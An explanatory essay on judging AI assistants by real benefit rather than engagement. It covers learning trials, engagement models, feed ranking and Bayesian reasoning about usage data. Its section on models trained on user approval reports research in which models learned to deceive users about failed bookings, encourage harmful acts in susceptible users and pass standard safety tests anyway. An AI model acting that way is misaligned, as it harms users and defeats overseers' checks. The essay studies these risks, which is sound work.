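*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and students practised on set problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with only their notes and textbook, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied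 the hint-giving version with correct solutions and common mistakes.

| Average score | Notes and textbook only | With ordinary chatbot | With hint-giving chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Each chatbot group's score is the first group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by about half. On the exam a few minutes later, students who had used it scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it, but they did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students with the hint-giving version thought they had done significantly better on the exam, although they had not. A school that relied on students' opinions would have had no reason to worry about either chatbot.

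Students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time. Its errors of logic greatly reduced practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a newer model that solved every problem correctly would not remove the harm, and students might rely on it more. However, the exam came in the same session as the practice, so the experiment measured what students had learned that day, not what they remembered at the end of the year.

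Some harms are even harder to notice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several medical centres, in which doctors looked for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the centres introduced AI, the detection rate in examinations done without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Other things may also have changed, so AI may not be the cause. But if the doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas, they would have had little chance of noticing, because they would not have seen the ones they missed.

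### Giving up sooner, for no obvious reason

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

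This comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. More of the weakest participants therefore probably stayed in that group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test beforehand and analysed results from 585 people. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. This is the better estimate. The effect is modest, but it appeared after a session of only about 15 minutes.

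The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They had scored about the same beforehand, but on three easy problems that would not have revealed much about differences in ability.

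A person who gives up on a fraction problem knows she has given up. She is less likely to blame the assistant she used ten minutes earlier, let alone one she used all last year, because the problem itself seems a sufficient explanation. Like the rat with the coloured pellets, she has both pieces of information but no strong reason to connect them. The participants also received the same pay however many problems they solved, and people may persist longer when a job or a grade depends on the result.

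### Knowing the cost and asking anyway

Even a user who understands the cost may not act on it. *Research platform overview* describes a 12-week experiment in which more than 200 chess club members trained on an app. Everyone received the same automatic tips, but one group could also ask for help that revealed the solution. According to Knowledge at Wharton, players who could ask for help improved by 30 per cent, while those with only the automatic tips improved by 64 per cent.

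The players knew that relying on help could slow their learning, yet INSEAD Knowledge reports that they asked for it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth. The app adapted its games to each player, so harder positions might explain part of the increase. A company counting requests would have seen use of the feature more than double, while the players who had it learned less than those who didn't.

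This is the closest human parallel to the trap-nest. A player who asks for help during a game gets it immediately but is a slightly weaker player next spring. One request makes almost no difference to the player's skill, so a player can make a reasonable decision each time and still regret the combined effect.

A delayed drawback can also involve something the user isn't judging. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 people reflected on their past year, then either wrote three personal goals or received three that an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals scored much higher on a standard checklist of qualities such as being specific and measurable. Two weeks later, 72.8 per cent of the people who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6 per cent of those who had received the AI's goals.

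People given AI-written goals immediately felt less commitment to them and less ownership of them, which was an early warning in this case. An evaluator who asked only which goals were better written would have missed it. The researchers assigned people to receive AI-written goals, so people who choose to ask an AI for goals may feel more attached to them.

### When the later outcomes were good

Using AI does not always leave people worse off when they later work without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI, and about 70 per cent of that group did. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored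 an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent.

Some of that gain may have come from cheating, since students with access to AI broke the rules of this first test more often. Excluding students who admitted cheating cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers found no violations in the second test, a week later. The students who had used AI still scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50 per cent, although a gap that large would arise by chance about seven times in 100 if AI made no difference. They also wrote somewhat better essays that day, again without AI.

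These students rated their own knowledge no higher than the control group did, so they hadn't felt their gain, just as the Turkish students hadn't felt their loss. But when the researchers asked them directly how much AI had changed their scores, their average guess was close to the measured effect.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which also had a good result. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes. Lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses, including practice exams, simulated clients and coaches that asked questions. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

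Neither engagement nor satisfaction with the course changed detectably, and both estimates were slightly negative. The engagement measure covered attendance, homework and activity in the course, not use of the AI tools, and it varied between classes. Still, a university that judged the tools by these two measures would have seen no reason to keep them. When the researchers asked students about the tools, 16 times as many said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. Those students were probably right, but the Turkish students with the hint-giving chatbot also believed that it had helped them on the exam, where it produced no gain. Students' favourable opinions of a tool therefore don't show that it helped them.

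AI tutoring has also compared well with human tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils taught by an AI did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. The trial tested a supervised system, since expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted, but they approved 76.4 per cent with almost no changes. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to postgraduate study.

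Some benefits also remain when people stop using AI outside education. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that people who had used AI on a problem-solving task did no worse on later questions without it, and that less educated participants did modestly better. The questions came straight after the task, so the study could not measure lasting skill.

Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies of AI and learning, so harm is not the usual result, at least in those studies. How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal. In Contractor and Reyes's own study, students who had AI write for them lost their advantage in essay quality within a week, while those who used it to explain things kept a lead on the test. These students chose how to use the AI, but the Turkish experiment assigned its hint-giving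 chatbot at random and also found less harm.

Study time could matter as well. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, but students at home may finish early and do something else. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that generative AI had reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. It was not an experiment, so its conclusion depends on whether the analysis separated the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over that period.

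### Approved at the time, regretted later

When people ask for advice rather than answers, the delayed harm may be a mistaken belief or a decision they come to regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to classify the conversations for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would hand over moral judgements to it, and that the user would let it decide or act on matters that depend on personal values.

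Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of software conversations. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that family members or government agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people apparently sent word for word.

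The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across subjects, so more generous ratings for personal conversations do not fully explain it.

Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they appeared to have acted or judged against their own values. This is consistent with users giving lower ratings when they can notice the harm. Someone who believes in a conspiracy that Claude has confirmed thinks he has learned something. But someone who sent Claude's message to a former partner and got blocked can see that it went badly, and some people in that position wrote that "it wasn't me".

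However, the low ratings are partly a result of the method. The researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and a person who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The high ratings for risky conversations are more informative, because they don't depend on the user knowing the outcome. But they don't prove that people prefer risky answers, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

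Regret is also probably more common than the study could detect. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could find regret only if the user expressed it in that same conversation. A user who left a thumbs-up, quit her job the next day and regretted it months later would count as satisfied.

### How long to follow users, and what to measure

An evaluator has to decide how long people should use the system and how long to wait before testing them. The chess players asked for help about five times a game in their first week, so a one-week trial would have missed the later rise. A trial of a product meant for daily use should continue until people have settled into a routine with it, which may take months.

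The wait before testing should depend on when the user will next need the skill. A week may be enough for a nurse who calculates doses on every shift, but a student with an exam in June should be tested in June. An immediate test is still useful as a first check. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used AI scored 89 per cent on a programming task, compared with 69 per cent for those who had not. On a quiz about the task straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41 per cent and the others scored 53 per cent. The gap on the quiz was almost the same two days later. Only 48 per cent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of code from their own submission, compared with 85 per cent of the others.

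A later test can show whether such a gap lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. The surprise matters because people who expect a test may revise and close the gap. A control group is equally important, because without one, ordinary forgetting could be mistaken for harm from AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups of undergraduates forgot a good deal within a week.

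The evaluator should test people without the system because their work with it combines their own ability with the machine's. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. They consistently did better with the AI than they could without it. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, so the gap between the groups is not clear evidence of harm, but an evaluator who saw only their results with the AI would still overestimate their own ability.

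A developer could object that users will always have the system, so testing them without it is like testing accountants without calculators. This is a good objection when the system is reliable and the skill has no other use. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The objection is weaker when users have to catch the system's mistakes. To check whether they can, an evaluator could add a third test, in which people have the AI but some of its answers contain planted errors. If people perform well when the AI is correct but miss the planted errors, their good results depend on the AI being right.

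Before the trial, the evaluator should ask users which skills they want to keep, and then measure those skills. The evaluator should also record how soon people give up on a hard problem and whether they carry out the plans the AI made for them. The evaluator could contact a random sample of users one month and six months after they receive advice, including those who left a thumbs-up, and ask what they did and whether they would do it again. Because people also regret messages they wrote themselves, the evaluator would need to ask the same questions of people who faced similar decisions without the AI to find out how much of the regret is due to it.

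## Check whether the system has changed what the user wants

Suppose a man opens an assistant four times a week in January and eight times a week in July. The company may have improved it. He may have found that it is also good at planning meals. Or using it may have changed what he wants, so that he now feels uneasy sending any message it hasn't checked. The usage log looks the same in all three cases, but in the last one, his wants are poor evidence that the assistant is good for him, because it helped to produce them. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI systems in general can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create.

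An evaluator can separate improvement from the other two explanations by keeping a random group of users on the January version. If their use rises from four sessions a week to six while everyone else's rises to eight, changes to the product account for about half the increase. Those changes could include more flattery as well as better answers. The other half must come from the users or the time of year. The evaluator can find out which by giving the January version to new users who join in July, because they have had no time to learn or change.

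Learning is harder to distinguish from a change in what the user wants. Someone who has learned what an assistant is good for should be able to predict which tasks it will help with, and a newcomer given the same information should soon use the assistant about as much. If newcomers know everything long-time users know but want the assistant far less, something other than information has probably changed what long-time users want.

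### How farmers raise attendance

A farmer can increase visits to a milking robot without changing the robot, for example by training the cows. Eastridge (2018), in *Transitioning of Herds to Automatic Milking Systems*, summarises a survey of 217 Canadian producers, 42 per cent of whom trained animals before the robot first milked them.

*Previous exposure to an automated milking system before parturition* (Brasier, Bergeron and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 Canadian farms that introduced heifers to the robot before their first calving with 27 similar farms that did not. In the first month after calving, heifers averaged 2.7 milkings a day on the farms with early exposure and 2.6 on the others. By the third month, both groups averaged 3.1.

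This looks more like learning than a change in wants. If training had given the heifers a lasting liking for the robot, they should have kept visiting it more often than untrained heifers, but the untrained heifers caught up. Farms that trained their heifers were also less likely to have frequent failed milkings, perhaps because the heifers were less frightened. Their milk contained fewer of the cells that increase with udder infection, although higher yields may have diluted them. Brasier and colleagues did not know the robots' settings or how often workers fetched cows. Farmers who trained their heifers may also have fetched them more in the first month.

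A herd's average number of milkings can also rise because farmers cull the cows that don't adapt, even if the remaining cows behave exactly as before. In the survey that Eastridge summarises, producers culled about 2 per cent of cows for this reason, with a range from none to 40 per cent. If cows that adapt come for milking 2.8 times a day and the others come 0.5 times, culling the 2 per cent that don't adapt raises the herd's average from 2.75 to 2.80. Where 40 per cent don't adapt, culling them raises it from 1.88 to 2.80.

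A milking robot's figures can omit cows that are still on the farm. Bovine Veterinarian's *Large Herds Share the Big Benefits of Switching to Robotic Milking* describes a dairy that still uses conventional milking for cows that "haven't taken to the robots". The farm keeps retrying its two-year-olds on the robots, and most adjust after a second training session.

Breeding works more slowly. *Genomic Selection for Dairy Cattle Behaviour* (Behren, König and May, 2023) lists estimates of heritability, the share of the variation between animals that comes from inherited differences. The estimates range from 0.02 to 0.51 for milking frequency, and the estimate is 0.07 for the time a heifer needs to get used to the robot. With a heritability of 0.07, a cow that adapts ten days faster than average would have a daughter who adapts only about a third of a day faster than average, if the father was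 average.

Breeding companies can still make progress because they compare so many animals. CRV's *More return with the milking robot index* draws on records of 3.5 billion milkings from 2.3 million cows. CRV says that using bulls with a score of 104 for milking interval, where the average is 100, adds about 0.1 milkings per cow per day and reduces the number of cows that need fetching. Its overall index also includes udder health, because selecting for very fast milking can harm the udder. Selection could still have side effects that the company doesn't measure, and the index wouldn't protect cows from those.

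Some people in the industry openly favour breeding cows to suit the milking robot. *Large-Scale Phenotyping of Livestock Welfare in Commercial Production Systems*, a review of breeding for welfare, calls selection for cows that are easier to train to the robot "highly desirable". Genus ABS's *Breeding the right type of cow to boost robotic efficiency* advises farmers to breed their less suitable cows to beef bulls, which keeps those cows' calves out of the next milking herd. The company's criteria for suitability include teat position as well as behaviour.

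These practices may produce a herd that suffers less, on average, in a robot barn. In Dairy Herd Management's *4 Tips to Reduce Fetch Cows in Robotic Milking Systems*, Trevor DeVries says that active, curious cows tend to visit more often, while fearful ones hesitate, kick off the equipment and may miss out on feed. But breeding bolder cows doesn't help the timid ones they replace, and it doesn't improve the robot.

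None of these effects is large in a typical herd, but a farmer comparing two robots may be looking for a difference of only 0.1 milkings a day. Software companies change their user base in similar ways when they teach newcomers with tutorials, lose people who dislike the product, and advertise to people who resemble their heaviest users. To avoid being misled, an evaluator can follow everyone who joined in a given month and record zero use for those who left.

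### When engagement becomes the target

A company can also use engagement to shape the product. It may keep whichever of two versions people use more, or train a model on users' reactions. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, each reply is scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the score measures engagement, high engagement afterwards shows that the training worked, but it is no longer independent evidence that the product is good for its users.

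A simple example shows how far use and benefit can diverge. A user looks at one item after another and continues after each with probability *p*. She sees the first item for certain, the second with probability *p* and the third with probability *p*², so the expected number of items is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

Suppose the time each item takes would be worth 2 to her if she spent it on something else.

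| | Original product | After tuning for engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing after each item | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Value of each item | 3 | 1.5 |
| Expected number of items | 5 | 20 |
| Expected net benefit | +5 | −10 |

Tuning has quadrupled use and turned a gain of 5 into a loss of 10. A company that measured only the number of items would consider this a great success.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model whether a user who foresees such losses would keep coming back. She has impulsive preferences, which respond only to the item in front of her, and considered ones, which also account for how else she could spend her time. The researchers treat the considered preferences as what she really wants.

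Let *v* be the average value of an item and *W* the value of the same time spent elsewhere. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but impulse may carry her on to another one with probability *p* each time. If she opens the app, the expected number of items is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and her expected net benefit is

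(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers the ones she sees only on impulse. If the expected net benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, by analogy with crisps. The next table shows what happens as *p* rises, with *q* = 0.8, *v* = 3 and *W* = 2.

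| Moreishness (*p*) | Items she wants | Extra items on impulse | Total use | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | +3 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | +1 |
| 5/7 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Stays away | Stays away | 0 | 0 |

As the company makes its content more moreish, use climbs from 5 to 7.5 and then suddenly falls to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises use leaves the user with no net benefit.

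Unlike the simple example, this model includes the decision to open the app and gives different reasons to continue different probabilities. It also shows that the user would keep returning at a loss of 10 only if she misjudged what she gets or was unable to stay away. Misjudgement is quite possible. If she believed that each item was still worth 3, she would expect to gain 20 from the product that leaves her 10 worse off.

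Engagement is sometimes a good target in this model. People benefit from staying longer if they do so because the content holds their considered interest, and each item is worth as much as before. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising use comes close to maximising benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The two can diverge when the most engaging content is more moreish, or when it holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item. A long series of instructional videos has the second problem if one short video would have been enough, as does an assistant that spreads one answer over five messages.

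The company can look for moreishness by asking people how long they want to spend and comparing their answers with the time logged. In the row where *p* is 2/3, the user wants five items and sees seven. The company can also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted use, because it is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

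In the model, the values of the content and of other activities stay fixed, so it does not cover changes in what people want. Suppose the woman in the simple example slowly loses interest in her evening hobbies, so that time elsewhere is now worth 1 to her instead of 2. Her 20 items now bring a net benefit of +10 instead of −10, although the app has not changed. Given her present interests, she is right to keep using it. But she now gets 30 from time that used to bring her 40, and a survey of her current preferences would not detect the loss.

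### What people read and what they ask for

Even when users' wants don't change, ranking content by engagement can give people things they say they don't want. In April 2023, Twitter chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this ranking against users' own judgements in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

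The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in a mixed order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The recent tweets provide a baseline, because a ranked feed full of angry tweets might only reflect the user's choice to follow angry accounts.

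Twitter's engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so an evaluator who relied on time spent would have concluded that the ranking served users better.

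Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect guide too, and some people may have claimed to want calmer tweets than they really enjoy. The audit covered a short period, so it could not show whether months of engagement ranking change what people want to read.

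The problem may not be specific to one company's formula. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, and traces the mismatch to engagement itself. If this is right, a company could predict engagement more accurately and still not bring the feed closer to its users' values.

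### Models trained on users' approval

A ranking system can only choose among posts that people have written, whereas a language model can write whatever earns its user's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model on ratings from its users. They used other language models to play the users, partly because exposing real people to some of the results would have been unethical.

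In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies good or bad. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the others. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases, but within a few rounds it began to behave harmfully, and this behaviour became more extreme.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
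|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Say the booking succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and has a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

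The advice setting comes closest to changing what users want. These users began undecided, for example about whether to try smoking, and the trained model made them much more likely to go ahead. Their satisfaction rose because the model had influenced what they did. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic, since they had arranged for users who took the harmful action to enjoy it.

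In another experiment, only some of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2 per cent of all users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A company that read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no susceptible users.

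Ordinary safety tests were not much help, because the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

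The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products. Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, and the models were small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Still, companies train on this kind of feedback, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew, and a system can learn to manipulate susceptible users even if most people aren't gullible. Evaluators should therefore separately examine conversations with the users who seem most dependent on the system, and check what happened to those users as well as how they rated it.

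### Wants that are easier to satisfy

A system can also raise its ratings by making people easier to please. A system that maximises engagement has an incentive to shift users' preferences in directions that are easier to satisfy, a risk Lange (2026) raises in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, citing Carroll and colleagues (2024).

Suppose a jazz lover likes half the tracks a music service picks for her, but would like nine in ten if she preferred chart pop. The service plays her 20 pop tracks and she likes only six, four fewer than if it had played jazz. If her taste then changes to pop, she will like, on average, four more of every ten later tracks, so the service makes up the loss after ten more tracks. A training method that rewards satisfaction over hundreds of plays could find this strategy by trial and error, without anyone at the company planning it.

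A system that learns only from reactions to the next track would have no reason to accept the early loss. The period over which developers measure success therefore matters, but a longer one is not necessarily safer. It could discourage a company from offering thrills that people soon regret, but it could also reward gradually changing their tastes. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but their training method was unstable over longer conversations. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

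The music service has done very well if we judge it by her new preferences, but if we judge it by her old ones, it has replaced music she loved with music she didn't care for. A satisfaction survey uses her new preferences by default, because she answers it after they have changed.

Lange argues that developers have duties to users who rely on an assistant over a long period, much as trustees have duties to the people whose money they manage. On this view, a developer that optimises for engagement or retention can have a conflict of interest even before any user is harmed, and must then remove the conflict, neutralise it or stop. Legal scholars dispute whether such duties apply to digital companies. The argument doesn't settle which changes in preference are acceptable, since a good teacher also changes what her pupils want.

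### Which changes count as learning?

People often want a product to change them. Someone may start a language course hoping that she will come to enjoy French films, and a rule against all changes in preference would prohibit that. An evaluator needs to distinguish such changes from ones that make someone a better customer but leave her worse off. Three possible tests are whether the user endorses the change once she knows how it happened, whether she could undo it, and whether it seems good by her old preferences as well as her new ones.

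Requiring informed endorsement rules out the clearest abuses. A traveller would probably not approve if she learned that an assistant had talked her out of a trip because its booking tool had failed. But the system has already influenced the person giving the endorsement. People who thought Cheng and colleagues' flattering model was objective might have endorsed its effect on them. Telling people about the influence may not be enough, since the warning labels that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested did not make flattery less persuasive. Endorsement is more convincing when the user has heard a good case against the change, preferably from someone with nothing to gain from it.

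Reversibility is a poor test of whether a change is legitimate. Learning to read is nearly impossible to undo, but few people would call it manipulation. If an app made someone crave it every evening for a month, the craving would be objectionable even if it disappeared after a week without the app. Reversibility does limit the damage from a mistake and make the change easier to study. An evaluator could offer users a break like the one in Allcott and colleagues' Facebook experiment, then ask whether they want their old habits back.

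Comparing a user's judgements from before and after using the system addresses the problem that the system may have shaped her endorsement, because it could not have influenced the earlier judgement. If the jazz lover had said at the start that she wanted to keep exploring jazz, the comparison would show that what she wanted had changed while she used the music service. However, an early judgement may only reflect inexperience, so it should count as evidence but not be decisive. A researcher who treated the first choice of Dawkins's caged hens as final would have kept them out of the outdoor run they soon came to prefer.

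If the user approves of the change both before and after it happens, it is probably legitimate, although she may have overlooked a harm both times. If she approved beforehand but regrets it later, the product has disappointed her. The case is hardest to judge when she would have objected at first but is now content. She may have found something good, like the hen that discovered the outdoor run, or lost something, like the woman who no longer cares about her hobbies. An evaluator would need to know how the change came about and whether the user's health, mood and friendships have improved or declined.

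The company should ask people what they want before they start using the product. It could ask new users of a companion app how many evenings a week they want to spend on it, which friendships and interests they want to keep, and what change in themselves would worry them. Six months later, it could ask the same questions again without showing them their earlier answers, then show them both sets and ask which they stand by. It could also put the same questions to a randomly chosen group who wait six months for access, to measure how much people's answers change without the app.

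This method doesn't work for a user who has no earlier preferences to compare with her current ones. A cow bred to visit the robot, for example, never had the wants of the timid cow she replaced. Similarly, a child who has had an AI companion for as long as she can remember can say whether she likes it, but not what she would have wanted without it. An evaluator would have to compare her life with those of similar children who grew up without one.

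## Decide how much the usage data prove

An evaluator who has run all these checks may have a dozen findings that support different conclusions. The evaluator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to decide how much each finding should count.

Suppose an assistant is either beneficial (*B*) or harmful but supplied with an attached reward that brings people back (*H*). For a finding *E*,

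*P*(*B* | *E*) / *P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*B*) / *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* | *B*) / *P*(*E* | *H*).

The first fraction on the right is the odds of benefit before the finding. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the assistant is beneficial divided by its probability if the assistant is harmful. Multiplying the two gives the odds of benefit after the finding.

Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and that users would return often to a beneficial assistant with probability 0.8 and to a harmful one with probability 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often people return to harmful assistants. If users do return often, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and the probability that the assistant is beneficial rises only from 0.50 to 0.57.

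The evaluator then removes the reward. Without it, the probability that users still return often would be 0.7 for a beneficial assistant and 0.2 for a harmful one.

| Finding | Probability if beneficial | Probability if harmful | Likelihood ratio | New probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users return often | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Users don't return often | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
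| Users return often without the reward | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.50 | 0.78 |
| Users don't return often without the reward | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Removing the reward is the better test because either result would change the evaluator's mind more than the same result would with the reward in place.

The starting odds matter too. If users keep returning without the reward, someone who thinks that only one such assistant in five is beneficial should put the probability that this one is beneficial at 0.47, not 0.78. An evaluator should therefore publish the likelihood ratio, so that readers can apply it to their own starting odds. A real assistant may help some people and harm others, so the evaluator should do a separate calculation for each group of users.

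### Don't count the same evidence twice

When both findings are favourable, the combined ratio is still 3.5. People who return without the reward would almost certainly return with it, so their earlier visits add no evidence once the evaluator knows that they return without it. Multiplying the ratios for the two findings gives 4.67 and a probability of 0.82, which overstates the evidence.

The same mistake is easy to make with a company's usage figures. Suppose sessions, time spent, retention, thumbs-up ratings and renewals are all high, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Multiplying the five ratios gives 4.2, which from even odds is a probability of 0.81. But flattery could have raised all five measures. If a harmful assistant that people return to is as likely as a beneficial one to do well on the other four, those four have a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.57.

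To combine two findings correctly, the evaluator has to ask how probable the second is given the first:

*P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *B*) / *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *H*).

Measuring the return rate across ten million users of a flattering assistant makes the rate very precise, but no better at distinguishing a good assistant from a bad one. An exam taken without the assistant adds more evidence, because flattery is unlikely to raise the marks.

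### One assistant from start to finish

Ledger is an invented assistant that helps people pay off credit-card debt. Users get an entry in a weekly prize draw each time they visit, and 70 per cent of them come back every week. The company wants to advertise this return rate as proof that Ledger is good for its users.

On the sign-up form, people report how lonely they are, what they want from Ledger and how much time they want to spend on it. The evaluator uses these answers to separate users who were lonely at sign-up from those who were not. Grouping them by their later use would be less reliable, because Ledger may have influenced that use.

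To give users a fair alternative, the evaluator has a sample of them spend a month with Ledger and a month with a human debt adviser, in random order, with each one tap away. They then choose which to keep. The company turns off the prize draw for another random sample and offers a third sample real money to give up Ledger for a month. The evaluator also recruits 2,000 new applicants, of whom 400 are lonely. A random half of the lonely applicants and a random half of the others get Ledger without the prize draw, and the rest wait six months.

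| Result | Not lonely at sign-up | Lonely at sign-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Ledger over the human adviser | 62% | 44% |
| Weekly sessions with the prize draw | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Weekly sessions without it | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Median payment required to give up Ledger for a month | $15 | $40 |
| Card debt after six months, compared with people who waited (95% confidence interval) | $600 lower ($300 to $900 lower) | $100 lower ($700 lower to $500 higher) |
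| Loneliness after six months, compared with people who waited, in standard deviations | +0.02 (−0.08 to +0.12) | +0.25 (+0.05 to +0.45) |
| Made a workable budget without Ledger after six months | 66%, against 58% of people who waited | 51%, against 50% |
| Used Ledger more than they had wanted to at sign-up | 9% | 47% |

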